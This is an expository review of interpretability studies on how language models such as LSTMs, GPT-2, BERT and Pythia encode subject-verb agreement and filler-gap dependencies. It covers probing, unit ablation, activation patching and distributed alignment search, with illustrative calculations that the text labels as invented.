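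Using minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German, He and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without assistant training. On syntax, a probe of the last layer scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave results in between. Assistant training hardly changed the probe's scores but improved the models' answers about grammar, which the researchers interpret as better access to unchanged knowledge.

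The three scores are not comparable enough to support this argument. The probe learned from labeled examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, whereas the other two methods involved no such training. The probe's training and test sentences also came from the same suites, so it could learn the regularities of their templates. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues had shown that simple rules based on word order or particular words do well on BLiMP.

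He and colleagues included a control in which they trained the probe on random numbers instead of each sentence's hidden state. If the probe beat chance on the random numbers, they lowered its score on the real hidden states. A probe that scored 95% on real hidden states and 55% on random numbers would end up with 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. But random numbers contain no information about the words in a sentence, so this control can't detect a probe that relies on telltale words or word order. Wang and colleagues guarded against this better by training on damaged newspaper and book sentences and testing on BLiMP, as did Li and Kim by fitting and testing on different collections. Their lower scores are more convincing evidence of a general signal than the 97%.

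### Where the studies disagree

The 2026 findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues because the studies probed for different things. A model's hidden states could encode that "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" contains an error even if a linear probe could not recover the link between "prints" and the verb. Li and Kim say that nobody has yet connected the grammaticality signal to representations of sentence structure. Neither 2026 study tested whether models with a clearer tree make better choices, a relation Agarwal and colleagues did not find.

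Researchers disagree about which evidence should count as the measure of grammatical knowledge. He and colleagues suggest that probe scores could serve as the "ground truth" for competence, while Agarwal and colleagues would give that role to behavioral tests such as BLiMP. Li and Kim treat the two as complementary, since in their data some constructions were easier to detect by probing and others by comparing probabilities. Their position fits the evidence best, because a probe can find a distinction that string probability obscures, but its score also depends on the probe's design and training examples, so it can't be the standard for judging the model's behavior.

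In their work on number, Giulianelli and colleagues altered the hidden states to see whether the model's word choices changed. Neither the 2026 studies nor He and colleagues did this, so the grammaticality signal might help a model choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates", or it might be a by-product of the computation that makes the choice.

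## Removing single units and predicting new errors

Ablation, switching off part of a network and measuring what it then gets wrong, can show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. In 2019 researchers switched off the 1,300 units in Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM one at a time and found two that carried the subject's number over long distances. The researchers predicted from how these units worked that such networks would fail on a rare type of sentence, and a later experiment confirmed it. Several transformers failed on the same type of sentence, but a larger transformer did better than people once its prompt included a few examples.

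### Two units out of 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Yair Lakretz and five others tested an LSTM language model on seven kinds of sentence, from "The boy greets the guy" to "The boy near the car kindly greets the guy". They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then retested the network with each unit's activity fixed at zero, one unit at a time. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form was more probable than the incorrect one. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

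| Words before the verb | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

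Removing unit 776 seriously harmed performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so the team named them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other unit had a comparable effect. Each removal barely affected performance on sentences with the other kind of subject or on sentences in which the verb directly followed the subject, so general damage to the network can't explain the result.

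Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences by almost 19 points, but removing the singular unit made little difference. The singular unit's role became clear only in constructed sentences that combined a singular subject with a plural attractor.

### How a unit stores a number

Two equations describe what an LSTM unit's store and gates do at each word t:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

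hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ)

C is the stored value, and C̃ is a possible new value, between −1 and 1, that the network computes. The forget, input and output gates are f, i and o. Tanh compresses C to between −1 and 1, and h is the unit's activity, which the rest of the network receives.

The next table applies the equations to the singular unit as it processes "The boy near the cars". The values are invented and simpler than the real unit's.

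| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Store | Output gate | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.72 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate lets in −0.9, which stands for a singular subject. Over the next three words, the forget gate stays at 1, so the stored value is kept, and the input gate stays at 0, so nothing new is added. If the forget gate were 0.5 over those words, the stored value would shrink to about −0.11 by "cars". If the input gate were open at "cars", the candidate value of 0.9 would cancel the stored −0.9.

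The output gate opens at "cars", where the network predicts the verb. The singular unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural ones, so its negative activity favors the singular. If the weights were −2 for "greets" and 2 for "greet", the unit would add 1.43 to the score of "greets" and subtract 1.43 from that of "greet". To turn scores into probabilities, the output layer raises the constant e to the power of each score and rescales the results to add up to one. The ratio of the probability of "greets" to that of "greet" would therefore be about 18 times as high as with the unit switched off.

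The gates of both real units behaved much like this. When the subject was plural, the singular unit's input gate stayed shut and the plural unit's opened. The one clear difference was that the input gates did not close completely until two words after the subject. The team speculates that this delay helps with compound nouns, whose number depends on the second noun.

### The other parts of the mechanism

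Removing either unit hardly affected "The boys greet", so the network must also encode number elsewhere. To find out where, the team trained a linear decoder to read the subject's number from all the other units at the moment the network processed the subject. They applied this decoder to later words in sentences with an attractor. It worked for a few words, but around the second noun its AUC fell to zero, meaning it got the number backward every time, because the other units had switched to the attractor's number.

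Ten of these short-range units had the same pattern of opposite weights to singular and plural verbs. Removing all ten hurt accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. The two long-range units nearly always held the right grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. The team therefore suspects that some agreement errors arise when the short-range units outweigh the long-range ones.

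Something must also control when the gates of the long-range units open and close. The team looked for units that track sentence structure, which they measured as the number of phrases still incomplete at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this number rises to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". The number tends to rise over the course of a sentence, so they chose examples in which it was unrelated to a word's position. A linear model could predict the number accurately from the network's activity, and it relied heavily on a small group of units. Removing the whole group lowered accuracy on sentences with an attractor.

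The activity of one unit in this group, unit 1150, consistently rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped right afterward, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. The unit also had unusually strong connections to both long-range units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While its activity is positive, these connections push the forget gates toward 1 and the input gates toward 0, the settings that preserve the stored grammatical number. When its activity turns negative after the verb, the same connections push the gates the other way.

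The team concluded that superficial heuristics can't entirely explain the LSTM's agreement. The evidence for the two number units is stronger than the evidence for unit 1150. Removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing a number unit, so other units can probably perform part of its function. The subject was also the first noun in all seven kinds of sentence, so the accuracy scores are consistent with a network that stores the first noun's number. The activity of unit 1150 during relative clauses is better evidence of structure, because a rule that released the number at the first verb would release it too early.

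### A sentence the network should get wrong

In a follow-up, Lakretz and colleagues considered sentences like "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to store the number of "boy" until "knows" and, in the meantime, store the number of "farmer" past "fathers" until "watches". If the long-range units are already storing the number of "boy", only the short-range units can store the number of "farmer", and they switch to plural at "fathers". The network should therefore get "knows" right and "watches" wrong.

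In the English network, the singular and plural units probably cannot hold one number each at the same time. Unit 1150 pushes both units' input gates shut until the main verb, and the two units also inhibit each other.

Lakretz and colleagues tested the prediction in Italian, partly because Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM handled nested sentences better than the English one. They first checked that Italian networks develop a similar mechanism, using this LSTM and 19 others that differed only in their random starting weights. In the original network, the most important unit stored plural as positive values and singular as negative values. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% on plural subjects with a singular attractor, a smaller drop than in English. Removing two units lowered the 20 networks' average accuracy on these sentences to chance. With more units removed, the networks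 chose the singular about 90% of the time. They also depended on very few units to store gender, which Italian adjectives share with their nouns.

The main experiment used four types of sentence, with 4,096 examples of each. In successive sentences, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In nested sentences, the second subject and its verb come between the first subject and its verb. Performance on the main verb was predicted to be good in all four types.

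| Type | Example, translated from Italian | Prediction for the inner verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | good |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | uncertain |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor |

The network made almost no errors on successive sentences. The activity of its main number unit returned to around zero after the first verb and then encoded the second subject, so the unit does more than store the first noun. In nested sentences, the network did better than chance on the main verb. When the two subjects differed in number, it also did better than chance on the inner verb of short nested sentences, though with many errors, but it did worse than chance on the inner verb of long ones, where it usually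 matched the verb to the main subject.

The below-chance score supports the proposed mechanism better than a score near 50% would have. Nested sentences are rare in text, and a network with too little experience of them might guess. This network instead consistently made the errors expected if the stored number were interfering. Lakretz and colleagues also cite experiments with artificial languages, in which LSTMs trained on sentences nested up to five levels deep still failed on deeper ones, so a lack of nested examples can't be the whole explanation.

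A researcher who had not looked inside the network would have had little reason to predict this failure. Earlier tests had shown that LSTMs handle long dependencies and relative clauses fairly well. The main subject and verb are also always farther apart than the inner ones, so if distance caused the errors, there would be more of them on the main verb. The researchers used the internal evidence to choose which construction and verb to test and to predict what the error would be. This also tested their account of the mechanism, since good performance on the inner verb would have counted against it.

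### Italian speakers on the same sentences

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have the same difficulty. They recruited 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers, who each judged 540 sentences over two sessions. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of error. The words appeared one at a time, two per second. The students pressed a key when they noticed an error, and after the sentence they chose "correct" or "incorrect". Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and the students learned after every sentence whether they had been right.

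In this experiment, an agreement error meant failing to notice a verb with the wrong number. The students made few such errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences, they made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger for the inner verb than for the main verb, as expected from the LSTM's mechanism.

A second prediction failed. If people had the same limit as the network, adding a phrase like "next to the fathers" should have made the inner verb much harder when the subjects differed in number. The students made more errors on the longer version, but the increase was not statistically significant. They also stayed narrowly above chance (p = 0.028) where the network fell below it.

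Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network and people could differ in degree, with the network able to manage one long dependency at a time and people two. They could also differ in kind, if people can apply the same procedure again at each level of nesting, which linguists call recursion. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations. The students' difficulty with inner verbs also doesn't show that people use a mechanism like the LSTM's. Lakretz and colleagues point out that a theory in which readers search their memory for the subject would also predict more errors on those verbs. The tasks differed too, since the network had to predict the verb and the students judged one they had already seen.

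### Three more words

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with eight transformers. Four were versions of GPT-2, two were versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and two were Italian models. The Italian models did so badly even on short nested sentences that the team considered them undertrained.

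On "The keys that the man holds are", the English transformers made few errors, and the largest GPT-2 came close to a perfect score. The team then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". Performance on the main verb stayed above chance in all the GPT-2 models, but on the inner verb they fell below chance for one combination of nouns, a singular inner subject between two plurals:

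"The keys that the man near the cabinets holds"

The RoBERTa models fell below chance on this combination and on its opposite, a plural between two singulars. Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, included for comparison, did too. The known mechanism can explain both of the LSTM's failures. The long-range units hold the number of "keys" and the short-range units have switched to the number of "cabinets", so both supply the wrong number for "holds".

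This explanation does not apply to transformers, which have no running store that could fill up. Lakretz and colleagues said the mechanisms behind syntax in transformers were poorly understood and left open whether these models use a strategy like the LSTM's, but they concluded that syntactic processing is more brittle in transformers than in people.

### Instructions and practice

Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison was unfair. As Millière describes the argument, the people in the Italian experiment had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had to continue a sentence with no indication of the task. Lampinen therefore put a few example sentences before each test sentence and tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind transformer, with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

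According to the summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the smaller model did at least as well as people when given two examples in the prompt, and better than people on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen notes that two examples contain less information than the instructions people received.

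Chinchilla is larger than any of the models in the 2022 experiment, so its success could be due to its size as well as the examples. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because according to Millière, GPT-3, which is larger than either version of Chinchilla, did no better than chance on the same type of sentence in another test. Two examples are too few to teach a model English agreement, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed in training.

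Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the hardest structures, even after the practice session. The students' narrow advantage over chance may therefore depend on what they learned during the experiment. This weakens the claim that people could process nested sentences while transformers could not.

The objection is weaker against the explanation of the LSTM's errors, because the researchers had already found a limit inside that network and predicted the failure from it. For GPT-2 they had only the errors, which could come from the model or from the way they tested it. The LSTM also did worse than the students, and that comparison is still unfair because the conditions were unequal, but the evidence for the LSTM's limit does not depend on it.

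Current models may instead outperform people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that large language models generally surpass people on linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. People have limited memory, so a dependency becomes harder for them to process as more words and clauses separate its parts. If Oh and Linzen are right, a large language model could handle nested sentences better than people do and still be a poor model of how people process them.

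### From two units to a few hundred

Later work on transformers found that agreement depends on a small part of the network, though more than one or two units. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced most of the preference for the correct verb in Pythia-1b, a transformer with about a billion parameters, to 18 neurons and one attention head. Neurons in a transformer are units in the layers that process each word position separately, so the head has to move information between words. Ten of the neurons process grammatical number at the subject, the head carries it to the word before the verb, and the other eight neurons affect which verb form the model predicts.

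The head does a similar job to the LSTM's long-range units, but it doesn't have to preserve number through every word in between, so this mechanism gives no reason to predict that the store will be full. Yao and colleagues also say that their set of parts is incomplete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition carry number too.

Agreement involves more neurons in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb in four kinds of agreement sentence. The model preferred the correct form almost as strongly when they left about 200 neurons active and set all the others to their average activity.

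These counts exaggerate the contrast with the LSTM because the researchers counted different things. The LSTM count includes only the two units that each cause severe damage when removed alone, while the transformer studies looked for sets of neurons that together account for most of the behavior. Agreement in the LSTM also depends on the ten short-range units and, if the team's interpretation is right, on unit 1150. That makes at least 13 units, not far from the 18 neurons in Pythia-1b.

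## Causal interventions in transformers

If a model makes more errors after researchers switch off a unit, the model relies on that unit, but the errors may not show what the unit contributes. Replacing the unit's activity with its activity from another sentence is more informative. If the unit carries the subject's number, the model should now choose the verb form that fits the other sentence's subject. Since 2021, researchers have used such replacements to trace agreement through transformers and to test whether different constructions share a mechanism. Accuracy can't show whether they do, because a model could do equally well on two constructions with one mechanism or with two. The evidence for a shared mechanism is good for filler-gap constructions and weaker for different types of agreement.

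### One intervention, step by step

In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on a sentence beginning such as "The keys" and stores its internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The key", overwrites one part of its activity with the stored values, and lets the model compute the rest as usual. If the model now favors "are", that part influences the choice of verb.

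Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measure the shift with a log odds ratio:

effect = log [ P(is) / P(are) × P\*(are) / P\*(is) ]

P is a probability in the ordinary run on "The key", and P\* is the probability after the replacement. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Run | is | are | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The key", unchanged | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 to 1 for "is" |
| "The key", one part copied from "The keys" | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 to 1 for "are" |
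| "The keys", unchanged | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8 to 1 for "are" |

With natural logarithms, the effect of the replacement is log(10 × 2), or about 3.0. A replacement that changed nothing would have an effect of zero. One that gave "The key" the same odds as "The keys" would have an effect of log(10 × 8), or about 4.4.

The result means little if the researcher copies too much. In a left-to-right transformer, the hidden states at "The" are the same in both runs because they don't depend on later words. Copying the complete hidden state at "keys" would therefore always produce the verb probabilities for "The keys", whatever the mechanism. For an informative result, researchers copy something smaller, such as one neuron or one attention head, or use longer sentences in which the noun's number could be stored at any of several words.

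### From the subject to the verb

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, replaced the activity of one neuron at a time in GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In some of their sentences the verb directly followed the subject, and in others adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause came in between. Their measure starts from a ratio:

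y = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form)

"Wrong" and "right" always refer to the original sentence, so for "The key" the ratio is P(are) / P(is). They then calculate two effects:

total effect = y(with "keys" in place of "key") / y(original) − 1

indirect effect = y(original, with one neuron's value from "The keys") / y(original) − 1

With the invented probabilities above, y is 0.1 for "The key" and 8 after changing the noun, so the total effect is 8 / 0.1 − 1 = 79. If copying a single neuron's value raised y from 0.1 to 0.12, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.2.

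In GPT-2, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. Attractor phrases lowered it, while adverbs raised it, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Larger versions of GPT-2 choose the right form more often but did not consistently have larger total effects, so higher accuracy does not imply a stronger preference. These averages need some caution because the measure has no upper limit, and a few extreme ratios can dominate them.

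The indirect effects had two patterns across the layers. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of the most influential neurons grew toward the top of the network. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates only when subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns. XLNet had only one, which they attribute to its training on sentences with the words in many different orders.

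The design of transformers may explain part of the difference. GPT-2 predicts the verb from the hidden state at the preceding word. If that word is the subject, neurons there can influence the prediction up to the last layer. If another word intervenes, attention has to copy the subject's number to the word before the verb in an earlier layer, and changes at the subject after that layer no longer affect the prediction. The model may therefore record the subject's number the same way in both cases but need an extra step to move it when another word intervenes. This would fit the circuit that Yao and colleagues later found in Pythia-1b, where an attention head carries number from the subject to the word before the verb.

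Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a similar division in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They did not want to describe the mechanism in terms of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of "features":

hidden state = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + error

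Each feature has a fixed list of numbers, v, and a value, f, for how active it is at the current word. The constant b is the same for every word, and the error is whatever the features fail to capture. There were 64 times as many features as numbers in the hidden state, but only a few were active at any one word. People rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons.

Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of swapping each feature's activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and kept the features with the largest effects. For agreement across a relative clause, these features formed two routes. In the first, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. The second starts the same way, but features that detect the boundaries of phrases and clauses help move the number to the end of the relative clause, where the model predicts the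 verb. The model handled agreement across prepositional phrases in much the same way, but agreement between adjacent words overlapped less with these cases, as in GPT-2.

On average, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison favors the features because each error term counts as one item but is a list of uninterpreted numbers. Leaving out the error terms for the main hidden states severely disrupted the model. The relative-clause circuit that the team analyzed in detail also had a high cutoff for inclusion and accounted for only 21% of performance. The two routes therefore describe only part of the mechanism.

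### Moving the end of a clause

Swapping number between sentences can show where a model stores number, but not whether it uses sentence structure to decide which noun the verb should agree with. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this by changing the structure that BERT encodes while leaving the words alone. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT follows English grammar, changing its encoding to place the verb inside the clause should make it favor a verb that agrees with "officers".

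The team trained a series of linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions in the space of hidden states. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, which seldom shows number in English, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn to detect grammatical number by accident. The team then altered the hidden state at the missing verb along these directions so that the classifiers would either all place the verb inside the clause or all place it outside.

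In the standard version of BERT, placing the verb inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 percentage points. Placing it outside lowered this probability by at most 2 points, from a starting value of only about 8%. In sentences that BERT had originally gotten wrong, the reduction was as large as 16 points. Neither change had much effect when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. A rule such as "agree with the first noun" does not predict this combination of results, so the experiment is better evidence that the model uses structure than its accuracy on the same sentences would be.

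Classifiers could detect relative clauses in every layer of BERT, but changing this information had the expected effects only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as a warning that a model may not use the information a probe detects. They are also cautious about concluding that the other layers don't use it, because their changes are linear and BERT's nonlinear later layers might have transformed the altered states in ways their method can't capture.

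Any intervention of this kind may also put the model into a state that no real sentence would produce. In this experiment, the team made a large change to hidden states, increasing the part that encodes clauses to four times its original size. The model's behavior could therefore result from the disturbance rather than its normal processing. This is less likely because changes along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern, and changes of other sizes gave similar results.

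### Searching for a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues found their directions by training classifiers and only then checked the effect on the verb. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that has the desired effect. Arora and colleagues used it on pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", where "is" should follow one beginning and "are" the other. Let b be a hidden state from the singular sentence, s the corresponding hidden state from the plural sentence, and a the direction, a list of numbers whose squares add up to one. The intervention changes b only along a:

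new b = b + (s·a − b·a) × a

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with b = (1, 3), s = (5, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 and s·a = 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6. The difference is 1.6, so the new state is (1 + 1.6 × 0.6, 3 + 1.6 × 0.8) = (1.96, 4.28). This state has the plural sentence's value of 4.6 along a and keeps everything at right angles to a from the singular sentence.

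Researchers start the search with a random direction. They make the replacement in many pairs of sentences and adjust the direction, without changing the model, to make the other sentence's verb as probable as possible. They then test the direction on new pairs.

*CausalGym* uses 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from SyntaxGym, to compare this search with other ways of choosing a direction. Because the search adjusts the direction until the model gives the right output, it might succeed even with a direction the model does not normally use. Arora and colleagues therefore added control tasks with arbitrary right answers, modeled on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. For example, the search had to make the model output "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". The table gives the average log odds ratios for Pythia-1b. Selectivity, as for probes, is the real result minus the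 control result.

| Source of the direction | Effect on real tasks | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random choice | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The search had by far the largest effect on the real tasks, but most of its advantage disappeared once the control tasks were taken into account, and the probe then did better. The search even found effects in a model with random weights, which had learned nothing about English. A large effect from this method is therefore weak evidence on its own. The probe's result is more encouraging than the earlier doubts about probes would suggest. Its training used only the sentences' labels, not the model's output, yet changing hidden states along its direction shifted the model's predictions far more than changing them along a random direction.

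In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris raise a more general form of this objection. A researcher who claims that a model computes some variable, such as number, has to specify how the variable corresponds to hidden states. Salhan and Voudouris argue that existing methods put almost no limits on this correspondence, which makes the resulting explanations hard to reproduce and often unfalsifiable. They propose allowing only correspondences that fit known linguistic rules and testing whether the parts identified are necessary and sufficient. Limiting the correspondence to a single direction is fairly strict compared with allowing an arbitrary function, but the results with "dog" and "give" show that it isn't strict enough.

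The search is more trustworthy as a guide to where information is, because it and the probe largely agreed on which words mattered in each layer. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "no" allows the sentence to continue with "any". In Pythia-1b, this information passes from "no" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has", and finally to "landed". Earlier in training, the model moved it straight to the end of the sentence and only later added the intermediate steps, a change that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

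### Filler-gap constructions

Many linguists hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain the same kind of dependency between a filler and a gap. Earlier tests compared surprisal with and without a filler and a gap, one construction at a time. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used distributed alignment search to test whether models process seven of these constructions, including the four in the table, in the same way.

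| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked |

When a sentence has a filler, the object of "liked" has already appeared, so the sentence can end after the verb or continue with "was". Without a filler, "liked" still needs an object such as "him". The team searched for a direction that switched the model between these predictions in six of the constructions, then tested it on the seventh. If each construction had its own mechanism, the direction should not have worked on the seventh.

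It worked, and its effect was larger than in two control tasks at every position from the filler to the verb. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links words some distance apart. The other compared verbs with and without objects, such as "liked" and "ran", which call for the same kinds of continuation but involve no filler. These controls make it unlikely that the direction only carried information across a distance or raised the probability of a period relative to "him".

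The sharing was incomplete. Directions transferred better when the fillers were both people or both things, a distinction that is not part of the usual linguistic account of these constructions. They also tended to transfer better when they came from common constructions or were applied to rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop solid mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. Directions found in single-clause sentences transferred only partly to sentences where the dependency crosses a clause boundary. The team notes that it is unclear how consistent a mechanism has to be to count as a rule, in models or in people.

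Two studies from 2026 tested these conclusions further. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, returned to plain activation patching, which doesn't search for a direction and so can't fit one to its training sentences. They replaced the output of individual attention heads in Pythia-1b and found that the same few heads, especially three in the middle layers, mattered in all seven constructions. A control task about capital cities and their countries showed a different pattern, so the heads were not simply moving any relevant word to the end of the sentence.

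They also tested distributed alignment search on sentences with new words and a new template. The directions it had found no longer worked well, while the results of activation patching hardly changed. This is a problem for Boguraev and colleagues, who used distributed alignment search, but activation patching now supports their conclusion about shared mechanisms.

The same analysis found no shared mechanism for negative polarity items. "Any" can follow "no", "if", "only" and several other words, and different heads and layers mattered for different words. Linguists have tried to explain why these contexts allow "any" by a property of meaning they share. High accuracy on "any" in all of them would not show whether a model had found such a property or learned the contexts separately. The patching results favor separate mechanisms in Pythia-1b.

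Kumon and Yanaka then amplified the three heads' output and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy improved on most filler-gap pairs where it was not already near its maximum, including types of gap that they had not used to find the heads. But it also improved on islands, negative polarity items and agreement across a phrase or clause. The heads therefore seem to do something more general than linking fillers to gaps, perhaps tracking relations between distant parts of a sentence.

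Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether a shared mechanism can develop from as many words as a child might hear. They ran distributed alignment search on a small GPT-2-style model trained on about 100 million words, including transcribed conversation and children's television. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalization, which children almost never hear. The table gives the largest log odds ratio after training on the full dataset.

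| Direction found on | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

Directions found in one construction also worked in the other, but less well. Desai and Nair had expected better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but transfer was better from the rare one to the common one. The effects grew with training, from about 0.8 after one million words to about 3 after 10 million, and exceeded 8 only after about 50 million. Since the same search found little in the barely trained model, the search alone can't have created all of the later effects.

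Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, long before they have heard 50 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that people need biases specific to language in addition to general statistical learning. Their results show that this model learned too slowly to be a good model of children, but not what would make it faster, because the one network they tested differed from children in many other ways. For example, it was trained only on text, without the sights and social contact that accompany the language children hear.

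### Do all kinds of agreement use the same units?

In English, reflexive pronouns and words like "these" also have to agree with a noun. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for units involved in each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They borrowed their method from brain research, where scientists find the regions that respond to faces by comparing brain activity when people see faces and when they see other objects. For each set, they compared every unit's activity at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and picked the 1% of units with the largest difference.

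When they repeated this on two separate halves of the pairs in a set, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. They then set the units to zero and measured accuracy on pairs they had not used for selection. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.91% in Gemma 3 to 0.76% in a DeepSeek model. The units selected in the DeepSeek model clearly responded to grammatical errors, but zeroing them hardly affected its accuracy.

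Setting units to zero raises the same concern about unnatural states as Ravfogel's intervention, because zero may be far from a unit's normal activity. The drop from removing random units gives some idea of the general damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also set the selected units to their average activity and still found larger drops than with random units, so the difference does not depend on using zero.

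They next compared the units selected for different sets. The table gives the average percentage of units that two sets had in common.

| Type of agreement | With the same type | With other types of agreement | With other grammatical phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This" or "these" with a noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject and verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

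Different types of agreement shared about two to three times as many units with each other as with other phenomena. Within most of BLiMP's other categories, the phenomena had much less overlap in their units. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 sets. The team concludes that these models have no general-purpose units for syntax but treat agreement as a category. They found a similar tendency in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. In Gemma 3, languages with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement.

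One of the team's controls weakens the conclusion. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact, and selected the units that responded to this change. These units overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units. That is only slightly less than the overlap between reflexives and other types of agreement, and more than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a change of word rather than to agreement.

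The team also tested the effect of removing units only on the phenomenon for which it had selected them. To show that two types of agreement share a mechanism, it would have to remove the units common to both and find errors in both, or transfer number from one type to the other, as Boguraev and colleagues did with fillers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the shared units still needs such tests.

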